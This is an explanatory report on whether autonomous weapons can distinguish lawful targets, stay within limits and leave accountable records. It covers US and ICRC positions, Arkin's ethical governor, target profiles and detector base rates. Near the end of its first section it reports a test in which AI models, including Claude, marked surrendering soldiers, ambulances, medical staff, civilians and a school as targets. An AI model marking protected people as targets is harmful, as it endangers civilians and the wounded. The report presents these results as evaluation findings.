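# Whether Autonomous Weapons Can Read a Battlefield, Stay Within Limits and Account for What They Do

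## What is claimed for autonomous weapons, and by whom

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by an operator. Armed forces have used simple ones for decades, mostly against incoming missiles, and machine learning has widened what such weapons might recognise and where commanders might send them. For more than ten years governments have debated them in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Many states and campaigners want binding limits. Supporters answer that a well-engineered machine can carry out a commander's intent more faithfully than people do and attack fewer wrong targets. Much of this can be tested, and anyone who has to approve, fund or command a particular weapon needs to know which parts are true.

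### Autonomous and semi-autonomous

The definition above is close to the US Defense Department's, which describes a weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". To engage a target is to attack it. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) uses the Department's definition as its main example of what it calls the standard view. A weapon meets this definition even if an operator watches it and can stop it. The Phalanx, a radar-directed gun that protects ships, is a working example. In automatic mode, it tracks incoming missiles and fires on them faster than any gunner could.

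A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, though it may guide itself to them. A pilot who fires an AMRAAM, an American air-to-air missile, has already picked the aircraft to hit, and the missile steers itself there with its own radar. A loitering munition, a drone that circles before it dives on a target, is autonomous if it searches for the target itself but not, as the Council on Foreign Relations explains, if a person designated the target beforehand.

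The same weapon can fall under different definitions depending on its operating mode. The Lieber Institute, in *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive*, gives the example of C-RAM, a land-based defence against rockets and mortar shells, whose mode determines which of the official US definitions it meets. A reviewer therefore has to ask about a weapon's operating modes as well as its model.

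The standard definition is broad: it includes landmines and does not require artificial intelligence. Until recently, Britain's defence ministry called a system "autonomous" only if it was "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", so it could say it had no autonomous weapons. In 2026 the Geneva expert group agreed on a definition of *lethal* autonomous weapons that largely follows the American one and adds loss of life. Lundgren and Wood still find it too broad, since falling debris from an intercepted missile can kill people on the ground. The choice of definition affects which systems count as evidence. Anyone who cites the Phalanx as proof that autonomous weapons work is using the broad definition, and the Phalanx shoots at objects that are easy to tell apart from almost everything else in the sky.

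### From sensor to attack

A weapon that uses machine learning takes in data from a camera, radar or heat sensor. Software called a detector finds an object in the data, classifies it and gives it a confidence score, such as 0.91 for "armoured vehicle". The weapon compares the score with a threshold. This object counts as a target if the threshold is 0.85, but not if it is 0.95. The weapon then checks the target against any rules its operators have loaded, such as the borders of the permitted area, the hours of the mission and the zones where it must not fire. It attacks if every check passes.

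Older weapons use a shorter version of the same chain. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, describes it in general terms in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*. Sensors measure properties such as heat, shape, speed or weight, and the weapon strikes when the readings match a target profile, the set of readings it treats as a target. For a landmine, the profile may be only pressure on a plate.

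Different kinds of error can enter at every step. The confidence score measures how well an object fits a category that the detector has learned, not whether an attack would be lawful, so a soldier with raised hands may score as high for "soldier" as one who is taking aim. Lowering the threshold makes the weapon miss fewer real targets but raise more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Unless the detector separates real targets from everything else perfectly, somebody has to decide how many false alarms to accept, perhaps months before the attack and far away from it. The rule check works only on facts that the weapon can sense or has stored, so it can keep a drone away from a hospital on its map but not from one that the map leaves out.

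### What the law asks, and of whom

Three rules of international humanitarian law govern attacks. Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects. It also protects anyone *hors de combat*, meaning out of the fight through surrender, wounds or capture. Proportionality bans attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The rule of precautions in attack requires planners and commanders to take steps to spare civilians, such as verifying the target, choosing weapons and timing carefully, and calling off the attack if the facts turn out to differ from what they believed.

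Some targets suit a target profile better than others. A warship or a missile is a military objective by its nature and remains one. A house becomes a military objective only when fighters use it, and it can lose that status within an hour. People are even harder to profile, because a civilian loses protection only while taking a direct part in the fighting, and a combatant gains protection by surrendering.

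Nobody in the official debate proposes to make the machine legally responsible. The United States' paper for the Geneva talks, *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), points out that the law does not require a weapon to work out for itself whether something is a military objective. Its users can confine it to an enemy headquarters complex, much as they would aim artillery at one, or equip it to home in on radar emissions that civilians do not produce. The ICRC agrees that people must judge lawfulness, but thinks they can do so only under tight limits on targets, place and duration. It argues that, because users will not know which object will set off a strike, or exactly when, they must assess beforehand every strike the weapon could make, over the whole area and time that it is active. On this view even a very accurate detector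 is not enough, because the commander still cannot know what its remaining errors will hit.

Reliability and predictability are different, though the words are often used interchangeably. Reliability is how seldom a system fails under stated conditions, and predictability is how well people can foresee what it will do in a particular situation. A detector that classifies 98 of 100 test images correctly is fairly reliable, but it is unpredictable if nobody can tell what sort of image it will misclassify. A rifle that jams whenever sand gets into it is unreliable in the desert but predictable, so an officer would know to take another one. A weapon's surroundings add uncertainty too. A mine has a simple mechanism, but the soldier who lays it cannot know who will step on it.

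The ICRC is most critical of weapons that change how they work by learning after activation, and of complex swarms, for which commanders would have only probabilities to rely on. It says that using a weapon whose output nobody can understand, predict or explain is like firing blind. Lundgren and Wood, who take no side on whether states should have autonomous weapons, agree that a system that learns in the field almost certainly could not undergo the testing it would need.

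### The claim and its sources

The official American case rests largely on two papers from 2018. In the one on human-machine interaction, the United States says machines should help "effectuate", or bring about, the intention of commanders and operators, and it offers this as a better goal than "human control". It argues that an operator who approves every recommended strike by reflex has control but exercises hardly any judgement, while a machine that takes control away can sometimes serve a person's wishes better. Its example is an Air Force system that takes over an aircraft about to hit the ground and hands it back once the danger is past. The example illustrates the principle well, but it is an easy case because pilots practically never want to fly into a hillside and an aircraft can measure its height. What a commander wants attacked changes with the situation, and often no sensor can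 measure it.

The same paper uses unintended engagements as a measure of failure. These are attacks that harm people or objects the operators did not intend to attack, including through unacceptable collateral damage. They include accidental attacks that kill civilians or friendly troops, and can include a strike on an authorised target if the two sides have agreed a ceasefire since the commander gave the order. The measure can therefore count a strike as a failure even when the weapon hit exactly what its operators told it to hit, but it leaves out harm that commanders intended or found acceptable. A perfectly obedient weapon would have no unintended engagements under a commander who cared nothing for civilians, so the American argument that obedience protects civilians depends on commanders who mean to obey the law.

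The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018) makes the more hopeful half of the case. It lists five ways in which autonomy could reduce harm to civilians:

1. Weapons can destroy or disarm themselves once they have missed or outlived their purpose, as some anti-aircraft shells already do.
2. Software can search drone video and other data for civilians whom commanders would otherwise overlook.
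3. Planners can estimate the likely damage of a strike faster and more often.
4. Weapons that identify, track, select and attack targets automatically can hit more accurately, and so need fewer shots and smaller warheads.
5. Robots and automatic defences can face enemy fire first, which gives soldiers time to think before they shoot back.

Most items on this list do not require an autonomous weapon. Better maps of where civilians are, for example, would help a human gunner just as much. The machine chooses the target in the fourth item and in the defensive guns under the fifth. For the fourth, the best-known evidence in the paper is the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam, which American aircraft attacked for seven years, in hundreds of sorties, before a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. Because people chose the bridge, the example is about hitting a chosen target and leaves open whether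 a machine would choose well. The CBU-105 is more relevant because it scatters submunitions that look for armoured vehicles and attack them. However, the United States gives no figures for how often such weapons have struck the wrong thing, or how often people did in comparable conditions.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin (2015), in *Counterpoint*, goes further than either paper. He is convinced that robots can eventually follow the laws of war better than human soldiers do. He does not expect perfection, but he thinks people behave so badly in battle that machines could do better. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when the situation is unclear. It feels no anger. It could carry better sensors than a soldier's eyes and combine more information in the time available. It might also avoid scenario fulfilment, the habit of fitting new facts to an expected story, which contributed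 to the American warship *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot working beside soldiers could also report their violations.

These reasons are not equally strong. A robot can risk waiting because it is a machine, provided its designers and commanders are willing to lose it. The claim that it will understand more of the scene is a forecast, and Arkin presents it as one. He also limits his thesis in ways that people who quote him tend to omit. He has in mind narrow missions, such as clearing rooms, countering snipers or guarding a perimeter in a demilitarised zone, and wars between states in which the machines would meet few civilians. He wants robots to work alongside soldiers, not replace them, and he supported a moratorium until research could show whether the benefits were real. His "ethical governor", software that would check a proposed attack against rules, is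 part of the same programme. Clearing rooms fits somewhat awkwardly in his list of missions, though, because it means judging people at close quarters, some of whom may be trying to surrender. The ICRC considers this kind of target the least suitable for a machine.

### Four claims in one

Supporters of autonomous weapons tend to combine several claims that a reviewer can test separately. One is that the weapon can distinguish lawful targets from everything else in the conditions where commanders will use it. Another is that it stays within limits of area, time and type of target, and stops when ordered to. A weapon can do one without the other. A landmine, for example, stays where it is laid but cannot tell a soldier from a child. A detector that mistakes tractors for tanks will do little harm on a weapon that cannot leave an empty stretch of sea.

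To test the claim that a machine leaves an accountable record, investigators would need to reconstruct which sensor data, software version and human orders led to a strike. The United States cites a requirement in its own rules for "traceable feedback on system status", but concedes in the same paper that operators often cannot see how current AI systems work. Even if a weapon logged every reading accurately, investigators could still be unable to explain why its detector misidentified a bus as a launcher.

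Finally, comparing autonomous weapons with people requires error counts for both on the same task, with the same information and under the same pressure. Neither a high laboratory score nor a list of human atrocities provides those counts, and there is less evidence on human error than the confidence on both sides suggests.

### Where the parties stand in 2026

*The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* (Rosen, 2026) recounts that the Pentagon's artificial intelligence strategy of January 2026 told officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into all contracts within 180 days. The strategy states that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In April the military revised its targeting doctrine without publishing the text. Bloomberg obtained it, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report in June. The doctrine describes current practice as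 "human in the loop", meaning that a person initiates each action, and foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight and keeps commanders responsible for obeying the law of war.

Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "Department AI technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets". The doctrine's chapter is about the future and the official was describing the present, so the two do not strictly conflict. But in 2018 the United States listed the Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot among its autonomous weapons, so the official's statement can be true only if "AI technologies" excludes older weapons like these.

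In June a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, its approval policy for autonomous weapons. The current version dates from January 2023 (Scharre, 2023, *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*). Public reporting does not make clear whether the department met the deadline. The department is also setting up a new command for these weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that the project's leaders had set deadlines for the command, two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed it.

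The ICRC has not changed its position, and the March 2026 version of its October 2025 position paper adds a summary and editorial changes. The ICRC asks states to adopt a treaty banning two classes of autonomous weapon: those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and those that target human beings. It wants all others to be limited in their targets, area and duration of use, used only where no civilians are present, and supervised by a person who can intervene. It acknowledges that most current use already roughly fits these limits, with supervised weapons firing at missiles, radars or warships, but it worries that armies are relaxing these practices.

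Supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons both quote selectively from the position of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, published in February, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models, are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.) He also called partially autonomous weapons vital to the defence of democracy, and said that fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense". He objects largely to current technology, which he offered to help the department improve, whereas the ICRC would still object if the models were more reliable.

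The statement came out of a contract dispute. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic insisted on excluding fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In March the department designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, which let it bar contractors from using Claude in defence work. Anthropic sued over both designations. In August a California court struck down one as retaliation for the company's public statements, and in September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). Neither ruling settles whether the models are good enough to choose targets. On 13 October the company asked the full appeals court for a rehearing (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the government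 opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

Neither side has softened its position since. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, repeating on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk. He complained that its terms also rule out weapons development and battlefield management. Anthropic's general usage policy does go further than the February statement. It forbids work on targeting, fire control or engagement, with or without a human operator. OpenAI has set a similar limit and kept its Pentagon work. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the company stated in July that its contracts allow no use of its technology "to direct autonomous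 weapons systems".

Newer models have given some support to Amodei's judgement. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* describes a November 2026 test in which the evaluation firm Vals AI asked leading models to draw boxes around military targets in battlefield images. Several models marked surrendering soldiers. Claude Opus 5.5 marked ambulances, medical staff and, in a single scene, 14 civilians. Shown real satellite photographs of a school beside a military compound in Minab, Iran, it marked the school in 69% of its responses, while OpenAI's three models never did. These results show how much a developer's choice of model can affect what gets marked as a target. They are not error rates for any weapon, because the researchers tested general-purpose models on plain requests, without the special training, additional sensors or rule checks that a weapon might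 have.

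## Turning a commander's intent into rules a machine can check

Military orders usually state a purpose as well as a task, so that soldiers can adapt when the facts change. A gun crew told to shell a riverbank so that refugees can cross will stop once they have crossed, even if nobody wrote that down. Software that checks rules cannot infer an unstated limit like this. Before an autonomous weapon can carry out an order, somebody has to restate it as conditions the weapon can check using its sensors, clock and map. These normally cover the types of target it may attack, where and when it may attack them, and the circumstances in which it must stop.

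Older weapons need much less description. An artillery officer decides where the enemy is and fires at that place, and the shell needs no definition of an enemy. *Target profiles* (2020), by the British campaign group Article 36, explains that traditional weapons apply force to a "where and when" that a person has chosen, while sensor-triggered weapons apply it to a "what". An officer who has the wrong place misdirects one salvo, but a weapon with a wrong description of the "what" can repeat the mistake at every matching object it meets.

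### Homing, advising and searching

How much the description matters depends on how commanders use the weapon. The United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019) distinguishes three scenarios, which can be called homing, advising and searching.

In homing, the operator has already chosen what to hit. The United States gives the example of a missile fired at an enemy air-defence battery that the operator has identified. The missile carries a library of the radio emissions of such batteries, compares what it receives with the library and steers towards the match. The United States considers the legal analysis almost identical to that for an unguided weapon, since the use is the same and only the accuracy differs. It adds that choosing such a missile could count as a precaution to protect civilians, if the homing works reliably. The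 missile only has to find the chosen battery again, though this is not trivial. The library describes types of radar, so if two identical batteries are within reach, the match alone does not show which one the operator meant.

When a machine advises, it assesses a possible target and a person decides whether to attack. Counter-battery radar, which works out where incoming shells came from, already does this. According to the United States, whether a commander may rely on the assessment depends on how often the machine mistakes civilian objects for military ones, how the commander weighs its output against other information, and how urgent the decision is. Acting on the assessment is reasonable if false alarms are very rare, intelligence reports support it and fighting is under way, but the commander should find out more before striking if false alarms are common, the context contradicts the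 assessment and the decision isn't urgent.

Advising can mean quite different divisions of work between a person and a program. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), writing for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that campaigns for limits on such weapons, rank human control on a five-level scale adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. At the highest level of control, a person finds the targets and starts the attack. At the second, a program suggests several targets and a person chooses among them. At the third, the program selects the target and the person only approves it. The American scenario could describe either the second or the third level, and a reviewer should ask which one a product offers, because an officer shown a single recommendation has less to decide than one shown several.

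When a weapon is used to search, the commander activates it against targets that he or she does not yet know about. The American examples are an active protection system, which shoots down rockets aimed at a vehicle or base, and a field of anti-tank mines across a mountain pass. The commander chooses a category of target, a place and a period, and the machine determines which particular object to attack and when. Only this use fits the definition of an autonomous weapon. The United States argues that the commander can still satisfy the duty of distinction by intending to attack whatever military objectives of that category turn up, provided the weapon identifies them reliably enough, or by sending the weapon into an area that is itself a military objective.

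The same missile may be able to do more than one of these jobs. The United States warns that a weapon designed for homing might cause unanticipated problems if its users set it to search. When a missile is fired at a known battery, its library has to be right about only that object, but if the missile circles over a province for hours, the library has to be right about every transmitter there. An approval that doesn't specify how commanders will use the missile is therefore too broad.

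### What a target profile includes by accident

Article 36 calls the target profile "only an approximation of intent". An anti-vehicle mine, for example, is designed for use against military vehicles but triggered by weight. If the threshold is 150 kilograms, a bus will also set it off. At a 2020 seminar in Rio de Janeiro, Elizabeth Minor and Richard Moyes of Article 36 used the term "remainder objects" for things that match the profile although nobody wanted to attack them. The weapon does not distinguish these objects from intended targets, since both produce the readings that trigger it. Their paper appears in *Rio Seminar on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, published by FUNAG, a foundation of Brazil's foreign ministry.

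Tightening a profile, like raising a threshold, makes the weapon miss more real targets. With a looser profile, commanders have to be stricter about where they use the weapon. Article 36 gives the example of a commander who wants to destroy armoured vehicles and uses a weapon that homes on the heat of vehicle engines. It may do that on an otherwise empty plain, but on a road with ten tanks and forty lorries, a weapon equally likely to pick any hot engine has a one-in-five chance of hitting a tank. The profile is the same in both places, so nobody can judge the weapon without knowing what else will be there.

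For this reason, commanders need to know what else can trigger a weapon (its "remainder objects") as well as its intended targets. Article 36 opposes testing a heat-seeking weapon only on armoured vehicles and then telling commanders that it targets armoured vehicles, because the test would not have shown what else it targets. With machine learning, even the developers may be unable to list the remainder objects. The features that a trained model relies on can be obscure, and the objects that trigger it by mistake may look nothing like the target to a person.

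A military radar suits a target profile unusually well. A receiver can measure its signal directly, civilian objects generally do not emit on some of the frequencies it uses, and the radar will normally still be a military objective six hours after the commander activates the weapon.

Whether a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities depends on status, conduct, intent and causality, according to the ICRC. In its example, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base for personal gain remains protected from attack, but one who steals them to help the enemy loses that protection for as long as the participation lasts. A camera might record the same thing in both cases. Recognizing when a soldier is surrendering is not much easier, because states have no single agreed sign of surrender. Some, such as France and Belgium, regard a white flag as surrender, while others, including the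 United States and Canada, take it as a wish to negotiate.

Engineers could write a profile for "person carrying a rifle" and measure how well a detector recognises one. The law uses a different category, so even perfect recognition of people carrying rifles would not establish who falls within it. The ICRC acknowledges that people also find these judgments hard. But a soldier in doubt can shout a warning, wait or ask somebody, while a profile includes those options only if a designer adds them.

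### Arkin's ethical governor

A more ambitious approach is to write down the legal rules as well as the description of the target. In 2009, with US Army funding, Arkin and two colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology built a prototype of the ethical governor, the rule-checking software mentioned earlier. They named it after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. The governor checks every proposal to use lethal force before it can pass from the software that proposes attacks to the hardware that would carry them out.

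The design stores each legal or military rule as a record. The record lists whether the rule forbids an attack or requires one, where the rule comes from, whether it is active on this mission, and what it means in plain words. It also includes a logical condition that software can evaluate. For the rule protecting cultural property, the condition is true when the weapon has identified a target with enough certainty and the target is near a cultural landmark. Rules from the laws of war go into a permanent store, and changing them requires two-key permission. The rules of engagement, a force's own orders about when it may fire, go into a temporary store for each mission. The entry that marks a rule as active can also record an operator's override, so a reviewer would want to know who may use the override.

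When the control software proposes to fire, the governor converts sensor readings, map data and mission orders into statements about the scene, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a medical facility". It tests the prohibitions first and blocks the attack if any of them applies. If none applies, it looks for a rule that requires an attack, such as an order to engage enemy convoys, and blocks the attack if there isn't one. This default is more cautious than attacking everything that scores above a threshold.

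A proposal that passes both tests goes to the part of the program that estimates collateral damage. This component tries the available weapons and release positions, discards any that would break a prohibition, and looks for the least destructive option likely to destroy the target. If no option brings the expected harm within the permitted level, the governor also blocks the proposal.

The governor refuses by replacing the command to fire with a null response, meaning no lethal action. In the prototype, the aircraft then continued its mission. The governor also reports which rule blocked the attack to the planning software and the human operator, so that they can replan. The design does not require the operator to confirm an attack that has passed every check.

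The team tested the governor in simulation and described two scenarios in detail, both with an unmanned aircraft carrying missiles and bombs. To give the governor something to restrain, they set the control software to attack every enemy target it identified. In one scenario, enemy soldiers had gathered for a funeral in a cemetery inside the permitted zone. The governor blocked the attack because they were near a cultural landmark. In the other, an enemy convoy had stopped close to a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a point from which the aircraft could release a bomb without damaging either building, and allowed the strike, although the people in the taxi might die.

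In both scenarios, the simulation supplied the facts the governor reasoned from. These included the boundaries of the zone, the positions of the cemetery and the hospital, and the fact that the mourners were enemy soldiers, which the governor would otherwise have had to work out from imperfect images. The researchers also set the military importance of the target, the blast radius of each weapon and the acceptable amount of harm, and they labelled these numbers hypothetical. They acknowledged that accurate target identification was a major assumption. The demonstrations are decent evidence that a program can apply such rules consistently to a correct description of a scene, but no evidence that a weapon could produce that description.

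The cemetery also shows how a rule can change when it is coded. The legal text quoted in the governor's record prohibits attacks on cultural property. The coded condition prohibits attacks on any identified target *near* such property, so somebody had to decide what counts as near and whether a cemetery counts as a landmark. This coded rule protects more than the legal text does, but another programmer's version might protect less. A reviewer could find out only by comparing the conditions with the law they are supposed to express.

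In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin counts turning treaties and battlefield ethics into a form that machines can use, and telling combatants from noncombatants, among the "daunting problems" that remain. He thought it too early to tell whether the project would succeed. Critics doubt that more work on the same lines will be enough, because legal rules are abstract, their terms change meaning from one situation to another, and some rules determine how others apply. Following them therefore requires understanding the whole situation, which some critics say can't be turned into code at all. That is hard to prove for every future system, and it is less obvious now that AI models can describe a scene in words. But models like these marked surrendering soldiers as targets in the Vals AI test, so for now the critics have the stronger case where the possible targets are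 people.

### Who weighs civilian harm against military gain

The most contested part of the governor is its treatment of proportionality. The prototype used a table that set the importance of an objective, from 1 to 5, against the expected collateral damage:

| Importance of the objective | Most collateral damage permitted |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 or 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High |

Presetting thresholds lets commanders and lawyers agree on the levels before the fighting, when they have time to argue. The weapon will then apply them in the same way throughout a battle. Legislators can also read the thresholds, which they can't do with a tired officer's instinct.

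The prototype's table is obviously flawed because it forbids nothing at level 5. Its categories also hide many judgments. The convoy in the demonstration was a level 2 objective, so someone had in effect classed possible deaths in a taxi as "low" damage. Better numbers could set a limit at level 5 and at least make such judgments visible.

The ICRC has a more fundamental objection, which better numbers would not resolve. Proportionality concerns a particular attack, and the expected harm and advantage can both change while the target stays the same. Destroying identical objects can bring different advantages, depending on the wider military situation. A tank advancing on a town and the same model abandoned behind a retreating army would match the same profile and fall in the same row of the table unless somebody updated the rating. Expected harm includes foreseeable indirect effects, such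 as those of damaging infrastructure a city depends on, as well as harm to people near the blast.

Supporters of autonomous weapons can reply that this requires the weapon to make a judgment that the law requires only of people. The United States says that the commander judges, when activating the weapon, whether the risk to civilians would be excessive. Its delegation in Geneva took the same position in 2017, writing in an answer quoted on an ICRC blog (2019) that commanders authorise lethal force based on their own understanding of the tactical situation. On this view, a table of thresholds is one more setting on the weapon, and the legal decision remains with the person who chose to use the weapon.

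The *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) lists what that person should consider. The factors affecting harm are the civilians likely to be in the area while the weapon is active, how well the weapon selects targets, the danger its strikes pose to bystanders, how many military objectives it is likely to find, and how well any precautions work. The advantages include protecting one's own troops and diverting enemy forces or resources. A weapon can provide some of these advantages without firing, as a minefield does when it makes an army go around it.

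The American approach is to weigh the expected harm of deploying the weapon against the expected advantage. The ICRC instead treats each time the weapon selects and strikes something as a separate attack, which begins when a person activates the weapon, so it wants commanders to assess every possible strike beforehand. It allows the advantage of several strikes to be counted together if they belong to a single operation, such as sending drones against the radars of one air-defence system. Otherwise, each strike has to be justified separately.

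The reply that the commander makes the judgment settles who is responsible, but not whether the commander knew enough to judge. The commander of a vehicle guarded for an hour in open country by an active protection system, with rounds that destroy themselves in flight, can foresee nearly everything the system might do. A commander who sends drones over a town for a day has only an average across many possible strikes to judge by, and an acceptable average can include a strike that kills a family to destroy a parked lorry. In both cases, a preset threshold is useful as a level of harm above which the weapon will not fire, whatever else is true. It is much harder to defend as permission to cause any amount of harm below that level.

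### An order to attack armour in a valley

Suppose a commander orders an attack on armoured vehicles in a valley until dusk. Her staff turn the order into four rules for a searching drone:

- **Target:** any object that matches the armoured-vehicle profile above the set threshold.
- **Area:** inside a boundary drawn on the drone's map.
- **Time:** until 18:40.
- **Stop:** when the operator sends a stop order.

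The staff have already had to interpret her order, turning "dusk" into a clock time. If she wanted enough light for an observer to watch the strikes, a rule based on brightness would have matched her intent better and would also have halted the drone in a dark afternoon storm. The account of the afternoon below generously assumes that the drone recognises armoured vehicles perfectly and obeys all four rules.

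| What happens | What the drone can register | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A tank drives out of the valley | A position outside the boundary | No attack |
| A ceasefire starts at 16:00 | Nothing, unless a stop order arrives | Attacks continue without a stop order |
| A tank crew climbs out with raised hands | An armoured vehicle inside the area | Attack |
| An ambulance parks beside another tank | An armoured vehicle inside the area | Attack |
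| The clock reaches 18:40 | The time | No further attacks |

The ceasefire changes what the drone is permitted to attack but not how the tanks look, so a better detector would not help. The 2012 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which the United States quotes, requires weapons to complete an attack within the period that commanders intended, or else to break it off or ask for further instructions. That rule covers a drone still searching for targets at 19:00, but not, by itself, a commander whose intention changes at 16:00, halfway through the period she approved. Strikes after 16:00 would be unintended engagements, however accurate they were. The change can reach the drone only as a message, so somebody has to remember that the drone is out there and the radio link has to work. Shorter periods would limit the damage. If the staff had to renew the authorisation every half hour,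 the drone could go on attacking for at most half an hour into the ceasefire, assuming the limit is enforced and the drone stops when its time runs out.

A rule protecting a crew that has surrendered is easy to write but hard to apply. Arkin's governor includes such a rule. If a target it has already identified has surrendered or been wounded, it withholds fire and sends a request for friendly troops to take prisoners. But something has to establish that the crew has surrendered, and the target profile describes a vehicle. After the crew leaves the tank to surrender, the tank may still be a military objective, but the crew is protected from attack. An order that seemed to concern only machines therefore still requires recognising human behaviour. Confining autonomous weapons to military vehicles reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because vehicles have people in them.

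Better drafting helps most in the case of the ambulance. The staff could add a rule against attacking any tank within 100 metres of a vehicle marked with a red cross or red crescent. If the drone can see and recognise the marking, it will hold its fire, and it can attack once the ambulance has driven away. The rule is cruder than a commander's judgment, since a nearby ambulance does not always make a tank immune from attack, but it errs towards protecting the patients.

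Article 36 nevertheless objects to relying on lists of things to spare. The law presumes that things are civilian unless there is evidence otherwise, but a list of exceptions protects only what the weapon can recognise. In effect, this makes civilians responsible for identifying themselves. A farmer's pickup carrying the wounded without a red cross would get no protection from the new rule. The group also worries about what will happen to the emblem once armies learn that it can stop certain weapons. The staff should probably add the rule anyway, because the drone is safer with it, but they should still find out who else is in the valley before they launch.

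## Telling lawful targets from everything else

The drone in the valley recognised every armoured vehicle without error, which no real detector does. A camera measures light, a radar measures echoes and a heat sensor measures infrared radiation. The detector has to infer from these measurements whether an object is a tank, using patterns it extracted from labelled examples.

In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2015) gives an example of a simple targeting rule. A weapon might treat every heat source the size of a human body as an enemy soldier if a radar echo typical of a firearm comes from within half a metre of it. Sensors can measure both, but the two readings together only establish that a person is near a gun, which is also true of a police officer, a shepherd guarding animals and a soldier who has just dropped his rifle at his feet. Sparrow regards such a rule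 as only half of what is needed, because the weapon would also have to detect any civilians whom an attack might hurt.

### From missiles to the wounded

Some targets require much more inference than others. The table lists them roughly from easiest to hardest, though different surroundings could change the order.

| Target | What sensors can measure | What causes errors |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming missiles | Speed, heading, size | Very little else flies like this |
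| Military radars | Frequency and pattern of the signal | Some civilian radar stations |
| Warships and submarines | Sound, shape, size | Merchant ships, in busy waters |
| Tanks | Shape, heat, sound, ground vibration | Farm and construction machinery |
| Military vehicles in mixed traffic | Shape, markings, movement | Civilian vehicles of the same type |
| Armed people | Outline, body heat, metal | Tools that look like guns, and civilians who carry real ones |
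| People who are *hors de combat* | Posture, movement, a dropped weapon | Unclear gestures and hidden injuries |

Incoming missiles are easy to identify partly because of how armies defend against them. In *Increasing complexity*, a study for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, Kayser and Pletsch (2023) point out that guns like the Phalanx stay in one place with their operators nearby, so the operators know what is in range. At sea, every ship has its own sound, which Sparrow thinks could help some weapons tell warships from civilian vessels.

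Sparrow thought in 2015 that existing systems could tell a tank from civilian cars and lorries. Other heavy machines are harder to tell from tanks. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Nathan Wood (2025) defends autonomous weapons against the charge that they cannot distinguish lawful targets, but acknowledges that some anti-tank weapons search for particular sounds or ground vibrations and might attack a digger or a tractor.

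Mixed traffic is even harder to tell apart because armies use civilian vehicles. Short of equipment, both Russia and Ukraine have used them to carry supplies, evacuate the wounded and launch assaults. The ICRC warns that a weapon built to strike utility trucks taken over by soldiers could easily attack similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians. A sharper camera would not necessarily help, since the trucks may be the same model.

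### Why most of a good detector's flags can be wrong

The share of a weapon's detections that are correct depends on the detector, the threshold and the base rate, which is the share of real targets among all the objects the weapon will encounter. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 people in a town are fighters. A detector that flags 95% of the fighters and 5% of the civilians will flag 19 fighters and 49 civilians, so only 28% of the people it flags are fighters.

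The manufacturer could truthfully call this detector 95% accurate, because it classifies 950 of the 1,000 people correctly. But civilians so outnumber fighters in the town that even a small error rate among them makes most of the flags wrong. If 15 of the fighters leave overnight, the share of flags that are correct falls to about 9%, although the detector has not changed.

Raising the threshold helps but has a drawback. In this table the low setting is the one just described, and the other two use invented but plausible figures.

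| Threshold | Fighters flagged, of 20 | Civilians flagged, of 980 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| Medium | 16 | 10 | 62% |
| High | 10 | 1 | 91% |

At the high setting, the weapon misses half of the fighters, and one in eleven of the people it flags is still a civilian. The detector could wrongly flag only about one civilian in 5,100 if it were to still find 19 fighters and be right in 99% of its flags. That false-alarm rate is roughly 250 times lower than its original rate.

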